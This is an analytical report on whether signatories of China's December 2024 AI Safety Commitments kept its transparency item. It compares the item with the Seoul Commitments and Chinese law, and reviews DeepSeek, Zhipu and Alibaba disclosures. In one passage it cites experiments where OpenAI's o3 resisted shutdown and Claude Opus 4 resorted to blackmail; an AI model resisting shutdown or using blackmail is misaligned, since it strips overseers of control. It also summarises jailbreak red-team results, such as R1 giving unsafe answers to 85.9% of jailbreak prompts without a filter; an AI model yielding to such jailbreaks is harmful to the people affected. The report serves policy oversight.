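# The transparency pledge in China's AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, and whether its signatories kept it

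## What the companies promised and how it can be checked

The AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) are a voluntary pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed on 24 December 2024. In the fifth of its six items, which covers transparency, the companies promise to tell outsiders how they manage safety, what their models can and cannot do, and what risks the models carry.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, issued the Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs the alliance's secretariat and drafted the text, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its research report on AI safety governance. CAICT is a think tank under China's industry ministry, so the pledge probably carries more weight than one from an ordinary trade association. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western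 Companies on AI Promises*, notes that AIIA recommendations and a joint pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which gives signatories some reason to think the Commitments may also become regulation.

Five of the original signatories are large technology companies or parts of them: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are younger companies that build large language models. iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and 4Paradigm are older AI firms with roots in speech, computer vision and business software. The rest are the payments company Ant Group, the security company 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. The English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) uses literal translations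 of the companies' legal names, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". By January 2026 there were 22 signatories.

In the other five items, the companies promise to set up safety teams and risk management, test models before release, protect training and user data, secure their infrastructure, and research frontier safety.

### Three duties

Item five is only a few lines long. Under the heading of model transparency it contains three separate duties:

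- A governance duty: to disclose, without waiting for a request, the measures the company takes to govern safety and security.
- A model duty: to give clear information about a model's capabilities, the fields it suits, and its limitations.
- A risk duty: to tell the public about potential risks, through model documentation, service agreements or other means.

The English wording of the model duty is softer than the Chinese. In English, companies "provide clear information", which a company could claim to do by briefing a paying customer in private. The Chinese verb phrase is 公开披露, "publicly disclose", so a private briefing would not be enough. The Chinese wording comes from CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a July 2025 update of the pledge. Item five of its English version matches the December 2024 text word for word, so the Chinese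 of the two versions is very likely the same too. The Chinese text uses the same verb, 披露 (disclose), for all three duties, while the English uses "disclose", "provide" and "inform". The Chinese is the better guide to what the companies agreed to, since they are Chinese companies signing a Chinese industry pledge.

### Where a disclosure would appear

"Model documentation" can mean several things. Developers often release a technical report, a paper on how they built a model and how it performed in tests. Many also publish a model card, a short document that lists the model's uses, limits and test results. Either could include everything item five covers or omit most of it. A technical report, for example, can consist almost entirely of mathematics and coding scores.

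Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully. CAICT describes specialists who act as attackers and try to make the model leak information, evade ethical rules or cross fixed red lines, including over long conversations and with images as well as text. In item two, signatories promise to do this before each release or update, but neither that item nor item five commits them to publishing the results. If the red team finds a serious weakness, the model duty arguably covers it, because it is a limitation of the model. But the company could withhold the test method, the success rate of the attacks and the comparison with earlier models without violating the pledge's wording.

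Some signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. This is a form of openness, since outsiders can test the models as much as they like and the developer cannot stop them. But releasing a model's parameters is not the same as disclosing its risks, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers what the model will do when someone asks for help with a cyberattack. Someone has to run the tests and report the results, and under item five the company is responsible for doing so.

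CAICT notes that businesses that build products on another company's model, even an open one, often know too little about its data, framework and parameters to deal with risks inside it, so they can only add safeguards around it afterwards.

### What the text leaves open

Item five has no deadline and no required format. It names nobody to check what companies publish, and a company that publishes nothing faces no penalty.

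*AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese AI policy, reports that CAICT followed up by asking signatories for details of implementation by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety evaluation. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, which seems fair. But the aim was to compile good practice for the industry, and collecting answers does not by itself inform the public or establish that the answers are true. In January 2026 CAICT still described practical testing, which could confirm that companies' disclosures are accurate, as future work for the industry.

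The item specifies so little that whether a company met it depends heavily on how one reads it. Under a lenient reading, any public document that addresses the matter it names is enough, while a strict reading requires that the public can learn the limits, risks and safety measures of a particular model or company.

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot, and the only relevant sentence it has published is in the service agreement: "AI-generated content may be wrong, and users should check it." On the lenient reading, this satisfies the risk duty, because it mentions a risk and appears in one of the places listed in item five. It probably also satisfies the model duty, because a tendency to make mistakes is a limitation. The company could satisfy the remaining duty, on governance, with a web page announcing that it has a safety committee. Meeting all of item five would then take perhaps an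 afternoon's work.

On the strict reading, the same company fails on every count. The sentence is true of every language model, so readers learn nothing specific about this one from it. To pass, the company would have to publish, in something like a model card, the error rate on medical questions, the kinds of prompts that still produce harmful answers, and what it has done about them.

The wording favours the strict reading for the model duty, but is roughly balanced between the strict and lenient readings for the risk duty. The lenient reading has some merit, because the text explicitly allows service agreements, which tend to be generic, and it is a bit unfair to hold companies to a standard they never signed. But the model duty concerns the capabilities and limitations of "the model", and a sentence that fits all models hardly counts as clear information about one. In the preamble, the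 signatories also describe their pledge as a way to earn trust and accept the oversight of all stakeholders, who can't oversee a company on the basis of a boilerplate warning.

### Comparison with the Seoul Commitments

Seven months earlier, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries had made similar promises at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, the Seoul Commitments). Singer concludes that the Chinese document was probably modelled directly on the Seoul Commitments, because the two are very similar and some of their wording is identical.

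The duty concerning models closely resembles one in the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promise to "publicly report" capabilities, limitations, and the domains where use is appropriate or inappropriate. Item five covers only the fields a model suits, so a Chinese signatory need not list the uses it advises against.

The gap is wider on governance. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the AI summit in France in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to be open about how they carry out these commitments, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models. An observer can check whether a framework exists and whether it came out on time, but item five contains nothing that can be checked in this way.

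But item five goes further on paper than the Seoul Commitments in two ways. It applies to all models, while the Seoul Commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It also has no exception for sensitive information. Seoul signatories may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society, though they should then share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The lack of an exception in item five probably makes little practical difference, because a company that can choose how much to disclose doesn't need one.

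Three companies signed both the AIIA pledge and the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen Seoul signatories. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. That was three days before the French summit opened and their safety frameworks were due. CAICT counted twenty Seoul signatories in September 2025, the original sixteen plus these four, so no other Chinese company had joined by then. The other fourteen signatories of the AIIA pledge had made no comparable promise at Seoul.

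### What the law already required

Chinese law already required some of these disclosures before December 2024. The main text, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has been in force since 15 August 2023. Article 10 requires providers to disclose which users, occasions and purposes their services are for. Article 4 more broadly requires them to take effective measures to increase transparency, and Article 9 requires a service agreement with every registered user. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service.

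In February 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out basic security requirements for generative AI services in a technical document, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024). A provider with a chat interface must prominently display the service's intended users, occasions and uses, for instance on its home page. It must also tell users about the service's limitations and summarize the models and algorithms it uses, on the home page, in the service agreement or somewhere else that is easy to find. A provider that offers access through a programming interface must put the same information in its documentation. The service agreement must warn users about intellectual property risks in generated content.

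This document is not a statute, but it has real force because companies assess themselves against it, clause by clause, when they file a service with the authorities. Developers had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of that year. The signatories almost certainly knew the requirements, since nine of the seventeen, or their affiliates, are listed among the organisations that drafted them: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, China Mobile, Huawei, iFlytek, MiniMax, SenseTime and Zhipu.

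The same committee came even closer to the wording of item five in September 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which is guidance and not law, recommends disclosing the principles, capacities, application scenarios and safety risks of AI products. The AIIA pledge followed three months later, so its transparency item departed little from what Chinese authorities already recommended.

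The legal background also includes rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025. They build on Article 12 of the Interim Measures, which already required providers to label generated images and video. Labels have little bearing on item five, because they identify content as AI-generated without disclosing the model's limits or how its developer manages risk.

A list of intended uses on a company's website is almost no evidence that the company took the pledge seriously if it had to publish the list anyway. The invented service agreement described earlier looks even weaker as evidence than it first did, because a notice about the service's limitations was compulsory ten months before anyone signed the Commitments.

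Disclosures that go beyond the legal minimum are better evidence that the pledge had an effect, and the law requires little public disclosure. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to regulators on request, but not to the public, and officials must keep commercial secrets confidential. TC260 tells providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but does not require them to publish what they find. The Interim Measures also cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they may well not apply to a company that posts a model's weights for download without running a public service on it there. If such a company publishes a frank account of the model's dangers, the pledge is a much more plausible explanation than the law, though habit, competition or pressure from foreign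 customers could also be the reason.

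## The joint disclosure of July 2025

The first public result of the pledge was a website meant to show how companies were carrying out the six items. CAICT and the AIIA opened it around the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai from 26 to 28 July 2025. The site offers very little evidence about item five, although CAICT itself had asked the signatories for the material.

### From the request to the website

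CAICT had given the signatories less than twelve weeks, until 15 March 2025, to report their practices. The topics it is known to have asked about, such as safety teams and evaluation datasets, fall under items one and two. Nothing in Concordia AI's summary of the request would have prompted a company to report what it tells the public about its models, though the summary may be incomplete.

The two foreign documents that CAICT offered as references, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were more relevant to item five. Each is a public document in which one named company sets out which dangers would oblige it to add safeguards or hold a model back. A signatory that published something similar would have met much of the governance duty, even on the strict reading. Instead, a little over four months after the deadline, the public got a collection of short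 summaries.

### Who disclosed

CAICT reported in January 2026 that 18 companies had disclosed 43 practices across the six items. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a recap of the conference, names the five companies that had raised the number of signatories from 17 to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. All five were already on the site in July, so the total did not grow over the next six months.

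CAICT's report does not list the 18. If all of them were signatories, which seems very likely, four of the 22 disclosed nothing. If some were not, the number is higher. At most five of the 18 were newcomers, so at least 13 of the original 17 took part. That is a decent turnout for an exercise companies could skip without penalty, though it shows only that they sent CAICT something.

The figure of 43 practices is less impressive, because there would be 108 if each of the 18 companies had reported one practice under each of the six items. If each entry describes a single company and falls under a single item, the average company reported about 2.4 practices and left most of the items blank. If the entries were spread evenly across the items, item five would have about seven, and at least 11 companies would have none under it, though the real spread could be quite different.

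An entry may also describe something several companies do. Concordia AI calls the entries "common practices", which suggests this, while CAICT's term, 典型实践 (typical practices), could refer to the practices of one company or several. Such shared entries could cover every company on every item, but readers could not tell which company did what unless each entry listed the companies behind it.

### What the entries reveal about item five

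CAICT reports that companies made disclosures on six subjects, including transparency, so the site presumably has at least one entry about it. CAICT gives five examples of the site's contents: the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The first three come under item one, red-teaming under item two, and emergency response most naturally under item four, so none is about transparency, which is item five. Neither CAICT nor Concordia AI reports how many entries fall under item five, what they contain, or whether they carry company names. On the available evidence, nobody can use the joint disclosure to show that a particular company kept item five.

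Concordia AI found the site's disclosures as a whole relatively generic, without detailed insight into individual companies' safety practices. CAICT gave a much more positive account, writing in its announcement of the updated pledge that foreign participants at the conference had highly praised the practice and results of China's voluntary commitments.

Both accounts can be true, since people can admire a scheme without studying its entries. But CAICT was promoting its own project, while Concordia AI had no obvious reason to be harsh. A few months earlier, Concordia AI had called the pledge Chinese industry's strongest collective position yet on AI safety, and it had just published a risk management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Its lukewarm verdict on the site therefore deserves more weight than CAICT's praise.

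Better-written entries would have helped only to a limited extent, because the site is organised around company practices. An entry on transparency might explain, for instance, that a developer publishes model cards or puts warnings in its service agreement. That would count towards the governance duty, but the model duty requires developers to disclose their models' limitations, not just describe how they publish them.

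CAICT's report also describes practices at several named signatories. These may not be the same examples as those on the site, but they give some idea of how much detail CAICT considers appropriate. China Mobile has issued guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure, services and applications. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and model interfaces for flaws such as unauthorised access. Both measures are sensible, but outsiders can't learn from them what the companies' models get wrong.

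The named models that CAICT cites as examples of dangerous behaviour are American. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. In Anthropic's own published tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario. CAICT gives no comparable result for any signatory's model. It had the signatories' submissions to draw on, so the omission is weak evidence that they contained no such results, but CAICT may also have preferred not to embarrass companies it works with.

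The site does not seem to have helped the industry much either. The March request was originally meant to compile good practice. Yet in the same report, half a year after the site opened, CAICT complains that information about vulnerabilities, typical cases and defences is still scattered across companies, and that the industry has no shared platform for exchanging it.

### Whether anyone checked the disclosures

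At the end of the conference, CAICT planned to work with the signatories on further disclosure and on testing. In January 2026 the testing was still a proposal. CAICT suggested sandboxes and cooperation with third parties, and pointed to a pilot in Singapore. In that pilot, the AI Verify Foundation, a body that promotes AI testing, had companies from several countries test their systems under a common framework, and published a report on shared problems and good practice. CAICT mentions no such check of the July entries.

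Lack of testing capacity is probably not the main obstacle. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since 2024, and its tests have found hallucinations, meaning false or unfounded statements, in more than 10% of the outputs of language models and more than 30% for models that also handle images or other media. A model's hallucination rate is the sort of limitation that item five covers. A customer choosing between two signatories' models would want to know the rate for each, but CAICT's figures are for models in general.

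According to *AI Safety in China #26*, a spring 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, CAICT has historically published its benchmark results in anonymized form. The results it published during 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. A new version of the benchmark, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests announced for the first half of 2026 cover only some of these risks. If CAICT published results by model, outsiders could compare them with each company's disclosures, and companies would have a much stronger reason to be frank.

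### The updated framework

On 26 July 2025, at the conference, CAICT and several other institutions released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, the updated version of the pledge. It contains seven commitments instead of six. The first five, including the one on transparency, did not change.

The sixth commitment originally covered research on frontier safety. It now also covers preventing risks in frontier fields and assessing how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings, but it no longer mentions AI agents or embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other physical machines). Concordia AI points out that the framework does not define these frontier risks. The new seventh commitment is on international cooperation, which includes sharing experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. Companies could do that in closed meetings with foreign experts, so it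 adds little to what they have promised to tell the public.

By then CAICT had been collecting the companies' practices for about four months. It could have used them to give item five a deadline, a standard format or a minimum list of contents, but it did not change the wording. Perhaps it thought stricter terms might deter companies from signing, but it gave no reason in its announcement.

It is unclear whom the updated text binds. Its preamble presents it as an initiative by members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The founding members are universities, research laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT, and none signed the 2024 pledge. The published framework has no list of company signatures. However, CAICT wrote that it would implement the framework with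 "the signatory companies" (签署企业), so it apparently expects the companies that signed the earlier pledge to follow the new version too. This uncertainty does not affect item five, because the companies had already signed the same words in December 2024.

### Was DeepSeek absent?

The framework's unclear status has led to a dispute about DeepSeek. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from a "second round of commitments" but gives no source. If DeepSeek had refused to renew its pledge, that would be important, since it is one of the best-known signatories.

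The opposing view is that the July document was a plan for follow-up work, not a second round that DeepSeek missed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

The evidence mostly supports the opposing view on signing. The published framework names no companies, so it omits Alibaba and Baidu as well as DeepSeek. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original group of 17, which implies that DeepSeek was still on the list in July. CAICT also links the July disclosures to the six items of the 2024 pledge rather than the seven of the new framework. But the framework is more than "a plan for follow-up work", since it consists of seven promises and a statement that its backers will treat them as a code of conduct. AI Frontiers may also have meant something other than signing, such as attending the launch.

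It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek disclosed anything in July, because neither CAICT's report nor Concordia AI's recap names the companies that did. At least 13 of the original 17 signatories took part, so one chosen at random would have at least a 76% chance of being among them. DeepSeek was not chosen at random, so this figure is only a starting point, but without other evidence it seems more likely than not that DeepSeek disclosed something. Even a confirmed disclosure would be weak evidence that DeepSeek kept item five if it was as generic as Concordia AI found the others to be. The documents that DeepSeek publishes with its models are much better evidence.

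### The agent commitments of February 2026

The AIIA organised another pledge in early February 2026, on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Concordia AI reports that 13 Chinese companies signed it. The pledge was timely because the agent OpenClaw was spreading quickly in China, and on 5 February a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry warned of relatively high security risks in some versions of it.

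Concordia AI does not give the terms of the agent pledge or name the 13 companies. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, published an account of the AIIA's 3 February plenary meeting, *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). It does not mention the agent commitments among the meeting's results, though it does record that the alliance wanted stronger industry self-discipline that year. Neither source shows that the companies took on a new disclosure duty.

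Such a duty would be useful, because a model card written for a chatbot may leave out what matters most about an agent, such as which files it can open and which actions it takes without asking. In its January report, CAICT recommended assessing agents for the safe use of system permissions and for transparency in how their algorithms reach decisions, but it did not call on companies to publish the results.

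## What each company published in 2025

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all published detailed capability results for their main 2025 models, but they differed a lot in what they disclosed about risks. DeepSeek came closest to meeting item five on the strict reading. The supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), contains a long safety report with some very unflattering numbers. Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on the model of the same name, includes one set of safety scores. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers capabilities at length but apparently has no safety tests. Five months later, Alibaba published the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), about a separate model that detects harmful text.

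In the table, "none found" means that a search turned up nothing, and "not checked" means that no one searched. The table doesn't show whether the fourteen unchecked companies published anything, or how much.

| Company | Main 2025 document | Governance measures | Capabilities and limitations | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 paper in *Nature*, with safety report (September) | Partly: content filter and safety training | Yes, with numbers for both | Yes for harmful content; none found for dangerous capabilities |
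| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 report (August) | None found for 2025; staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 | Yes, with one safety weakness named | Partly: scores on one benchmark |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 report (May); Qwen3Guard report (October) | Partly: safety policy for the Qwen3Guard filter | Capabilities yes; limitations mostly left to the scores | None found for Qwen3; harm categories in the Qwen3Guard report |
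| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 report, not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Tencent | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Volcano Engine (ByteDance) | Not checked | Not checked for 2025; new ByteDance safety department in 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Huawei | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Ant Group | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
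| MiniMax | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| 01.AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| iFlytek | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| SenseTime | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| China Mobile | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| China Telecom's AI subsidiary | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
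| 360 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Megvii | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| 4Paradigm | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The *Nature* paper came out in mid-September (Gibney, 2025, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). At least some of the published safety results date from after the release. DeepSeek took several scores from an outside website in April, and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February according to the technology site tech360.tv. DeepSeek may have run other tests before the release, as item two requires, but these results don't show that it did.

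DeepSeek's own service runs R1 with a filter that the downloadable version lacks. The service compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation and eleven safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks whether the answer breaks any of them. The system can then withdraw the answer. DeepSeek published the full instructions it gives V3 and reported its main results both with and without the filter.

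For its most informative test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from gambling to breaches of academic ethics. With English translations, that makes 1,120 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human judges in more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into dropping its safety rules, drawn from a collection of 2,232 templates. The *Nature* supplement gives these results:

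| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
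| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The 85.9% is probably the most useful number that any of the three companies published, because it shows anyone who downloads R1 that most jailbreaks of this kind succeed without extra protection. DeepSeek also advises developers who offer R1 as a service to add a similar filter. The strict reading of item five calls for this sort of specific warning. Chinese rules did not require DeepSeek to publish it, so the pledge may have influenced the decision, though the journal's reviewers may equally have asked for safety results.

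DeepSeek's commentary plays down the weaknesses in its results. It claims that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well, but this is true only with the filter, when 6.6% of answers were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek also suggests that open models face worse jailbreak problems than closed ones because people run them without a filter. But Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 gave about as many unsafe answers under attack as the closed GPT-4o, so openness is probably not the main reason for R1's result.

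On six public safety benchmarks, R1 averaged 95.0% with the filter, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 94.6%. Without the filter it averaged 85.9%, and the whole drop comes from one benchmark, HarmBench, where R1's safety score fell from 89.3% to 35.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score there to copyright, because the model would write out song lyrics on request. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning and scored only the final answers, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose to 58.0%. Much of the unsafe text was apparently in the reasoning, which people who run the model themselves can read.

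Fang Liang, an expert member of the AIIA, welcomed the paper's more "granular" detail about DeepSeek's testing, including red-team tests based on an Anthropic framework, tech360.tv reported. The framework is a set of attack prompts that Anthropic collected earlier, and DeepSeek copied the scores from HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford, so the jailbreak test is much better evidence of DeepSeek's own work.

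DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter, which DeepSeek presents as a moderate level of safety, and 85.9% with it. A safe answer earns five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that refused every question would score 80%, higher than R1 without the filter.

A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek trained R1 to be safer. The company collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a second model that scored R1's answers, including the reasoning, during training. The paper also warns that outsiders could jailbreak the released model or remove its safeguards by training it further.

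All of these tests measure what R1 is willing to write, not how much it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, which matters more for severe risks. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek completed an evaluation of frontier risks and did not release the results. If this is right, DeepSeek withheld some of the information most relevant to the risk duty. Chang and Hsiao link such secrecy to Beijing's own caution about AI risks, which would make it awkward for companies to give CAICT the openness it is asking for.

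DeepSeek disclosed less about governance. The filter and the safety training are real measures, but no document found so far explains who at DeepSeek can stop a release, or what test result would make them do so. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes DeepSeek as saying it uses public internet data and data licensed from third parties. The quotation probably comes from DeepSeek's September 2025 statement on its models' principles and training methods. It discloses where the data came from, but users learn little from it about the model's limits or risks.

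### Zhipu before and after the pledge

Zhipu published its safety and capability results in the same report, while DeepSeek published its safety results months later. Zhipu used SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English on seven subjects, including mental health, illegal activities and privacy. In *GLM-4.5*, Zhipu reports an overall score of 89.9%, close to GPT-4.1 at 89.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 90.5%.

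Zhipu admits one weakness, on unfairness and bias, where GLM-4.5 got its lowest score, 77.4%. That was still the second-best result among the seven models compared, so the problem is common to all of them. GLM-4.5 did worse relative to its rivals on offensiveness, where its score of 83.0% ranked sixth. Zhipu's commentary does not mention this result.

A bigger problem is that SafetyBench is multiple-choice, so it tests whether a model recognises the safe answer when it sees one, not whether it refuses a harmful request. In Zhipu's table, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5%, while DeepSeek found that the original R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts. The versions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a respectable SafetyBench score is weak evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks.

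Zhipu is more informative about ordinary limitations. GLM-4.5 answered 26.4% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 54.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhipu also describes training the model to stop mixing languages, repeating itself and making formatting mistakes, faults that it says often affect less than 1% of outputs. A customer could use this information, and it partly meets the model duty even on the strict reading.

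In June 2024, before the pledge, Zhipu's *ChatGLM* (2024) reported testing the company's GLM-4 model on the same benchmark. The test used only the Chinese questions and left out highly sensitive ones, because some companies' content filters would have distorted the comparison. The report found GLM-4 competitive on most subjects and comparable overall to Claude 3 Opus.

By August 2025 Zhipu was comparing its model with more and newer rivals on the same benchmark, and it named a subject on which the model needed to improve. But its coverage of safety had shrunk from a section called "Safety and Risks" to one paragraph and a table in the evaluation chapter. If the pledge had changed Zhipu's testing much, the 2025 report would probably have included a new kind of test, such as red-teaming results. Comparing the two reports also does not isolate the effect of the AIIA pledge, because Zhipu had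 signed the Seoul Commitments a month before the 2024 report.

### Alibaba

Alibaba's Qwen3 is a family of eight open-weight models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* covers their capabilities thoroughly and compares the largest model with rivals on 23 benchmarks. That model scored 81.5% on the 2025 round of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The report also includes weaker results, such as 71.1% on a set of difficult science questions where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0%. The closest thing to a safety test in the report is CounterFactQA, an in-house benchmark that checks whether the model notices a false premise or makes up an answer.

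Alibaba appears to have published nothing systematic about Qwen3's risks. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* reviewed the model's technical report and its pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code. It found scattered remarks on safety, but no full list of risks, no measured results for them, no account of the safeguards added in training, and no thresholds at which Alibaba would hold a model back.

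Alibaba became less open in one respect. It had disclosed how much the training data for Qwen2, an earlier model, overlapped with the questions used to test it, but Stanford CRFM found no such figures for Qwen3. The overlap matters for the model duty because a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is.

Some of Alibaba's disclosures are in service documents. The company promises three months' notice before it withdraws a main model from its cloud platform, and it discloses in its chatbot's privacy policy that it may use users' content, with identifying details removed, to improve its models. These disclosures are useful but have little to do with safety risks.

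DeepSeek's paper is a better source on the safety of an Alibaba model than Alibaba's own May report on Qwen3. DeepSeek tested Qwen2.5, the previous generation, and found that jailbreaks raised its share of unsafe answers from 13.8% to 29.7%. Alibaba's report included no comparable figure for Qwen3.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* of October describes Qwen3Guard, a classifier that labels users' requests and models' answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. Alibaba defines nine categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and jailbreaks, which is close to the list of risks that was missing in May. Alibaba also reports an experiment in which using the classifier to train a model made that model substantially safer. However, most of the results measure how well Qwen3Guard detects harmful text, not how often Qwen3 produces it.

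Alibaba reports an average F1 score of 90.0 for its largest Qwen3Guard classifier on English requests, compared with 87.0 for the best competitor. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Qwen3Guard can run in a strict mode, which treats controversial cases as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe, and Alibaba's average uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. The average is about 86.2 in strict mode alone and about 86.3 in loose mode alone, both slightly below the competitor. A developer who has to pick one mode in advance would get results closer to these. Alibaba discloses its method and publishes both sets of scores, from which the single-mode averages can be calculated.

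On the strict reading, Alibaba's documents meet the model duty on capabilities but do much less on limitations and risks. Alibaba does better on the lenient reading because the Qwen3Guard report discusses risks publicly, though it came out five months after the Qwen3 report.

### The other fourteen signatories

Baidu is the most important gap in the table because ERNIE 4.5 was a major release, and it is not yet known how much of its report, if any, covers safety. The same information is missing for the other model developers: MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group, 01.AI, iFlytek and SenseTime.

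DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba are probably more open than the average signatory, at least about capabilities. All three release open-weight models and write long technical reports in English to attract developers around the world. A company that mainly sells closed models to Chinese businesses has less reason to do this.

China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary may be more likely to describe their safety work in corporate reports or white papers than in papers about a model. 360, Megvii and 4Paradigm are less known for large language models, so they may have had fewer models for the model duty to cover in 2025. The governance duty still applied to all of these companies, because a company can disclose how it manages safety without releasing anything new.

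### Changes in 2026

Two developments in 2026 affect the governance column. In September, Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a later model in Zhipu's series. In a staged release, a developer usually gives a limited group access before opening the model to everyone, which leaves time to find problems. That time is especially valuable for an open-weight model, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. A staged release is also a safety measure that outsiders can see, and nothing similar turned up for Zhipu in 2025.

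In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. The department mainly helps with item one, which asks for safety teams. The strict reading of the governance duty would also require ByteDance to tell the public what the department does and whether it can delay a release.

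## How outside assessors rated the companies' disclosures

No outside assessor appears to have scored the signatories on item five itself, though such a study would be feasible. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. The average score was 53%, so a mediocre score would not make the Chinese signatories unusual. Wang and colleagues argue that companies should disclose how they keep their pledges, in a form that outsiders can verify.

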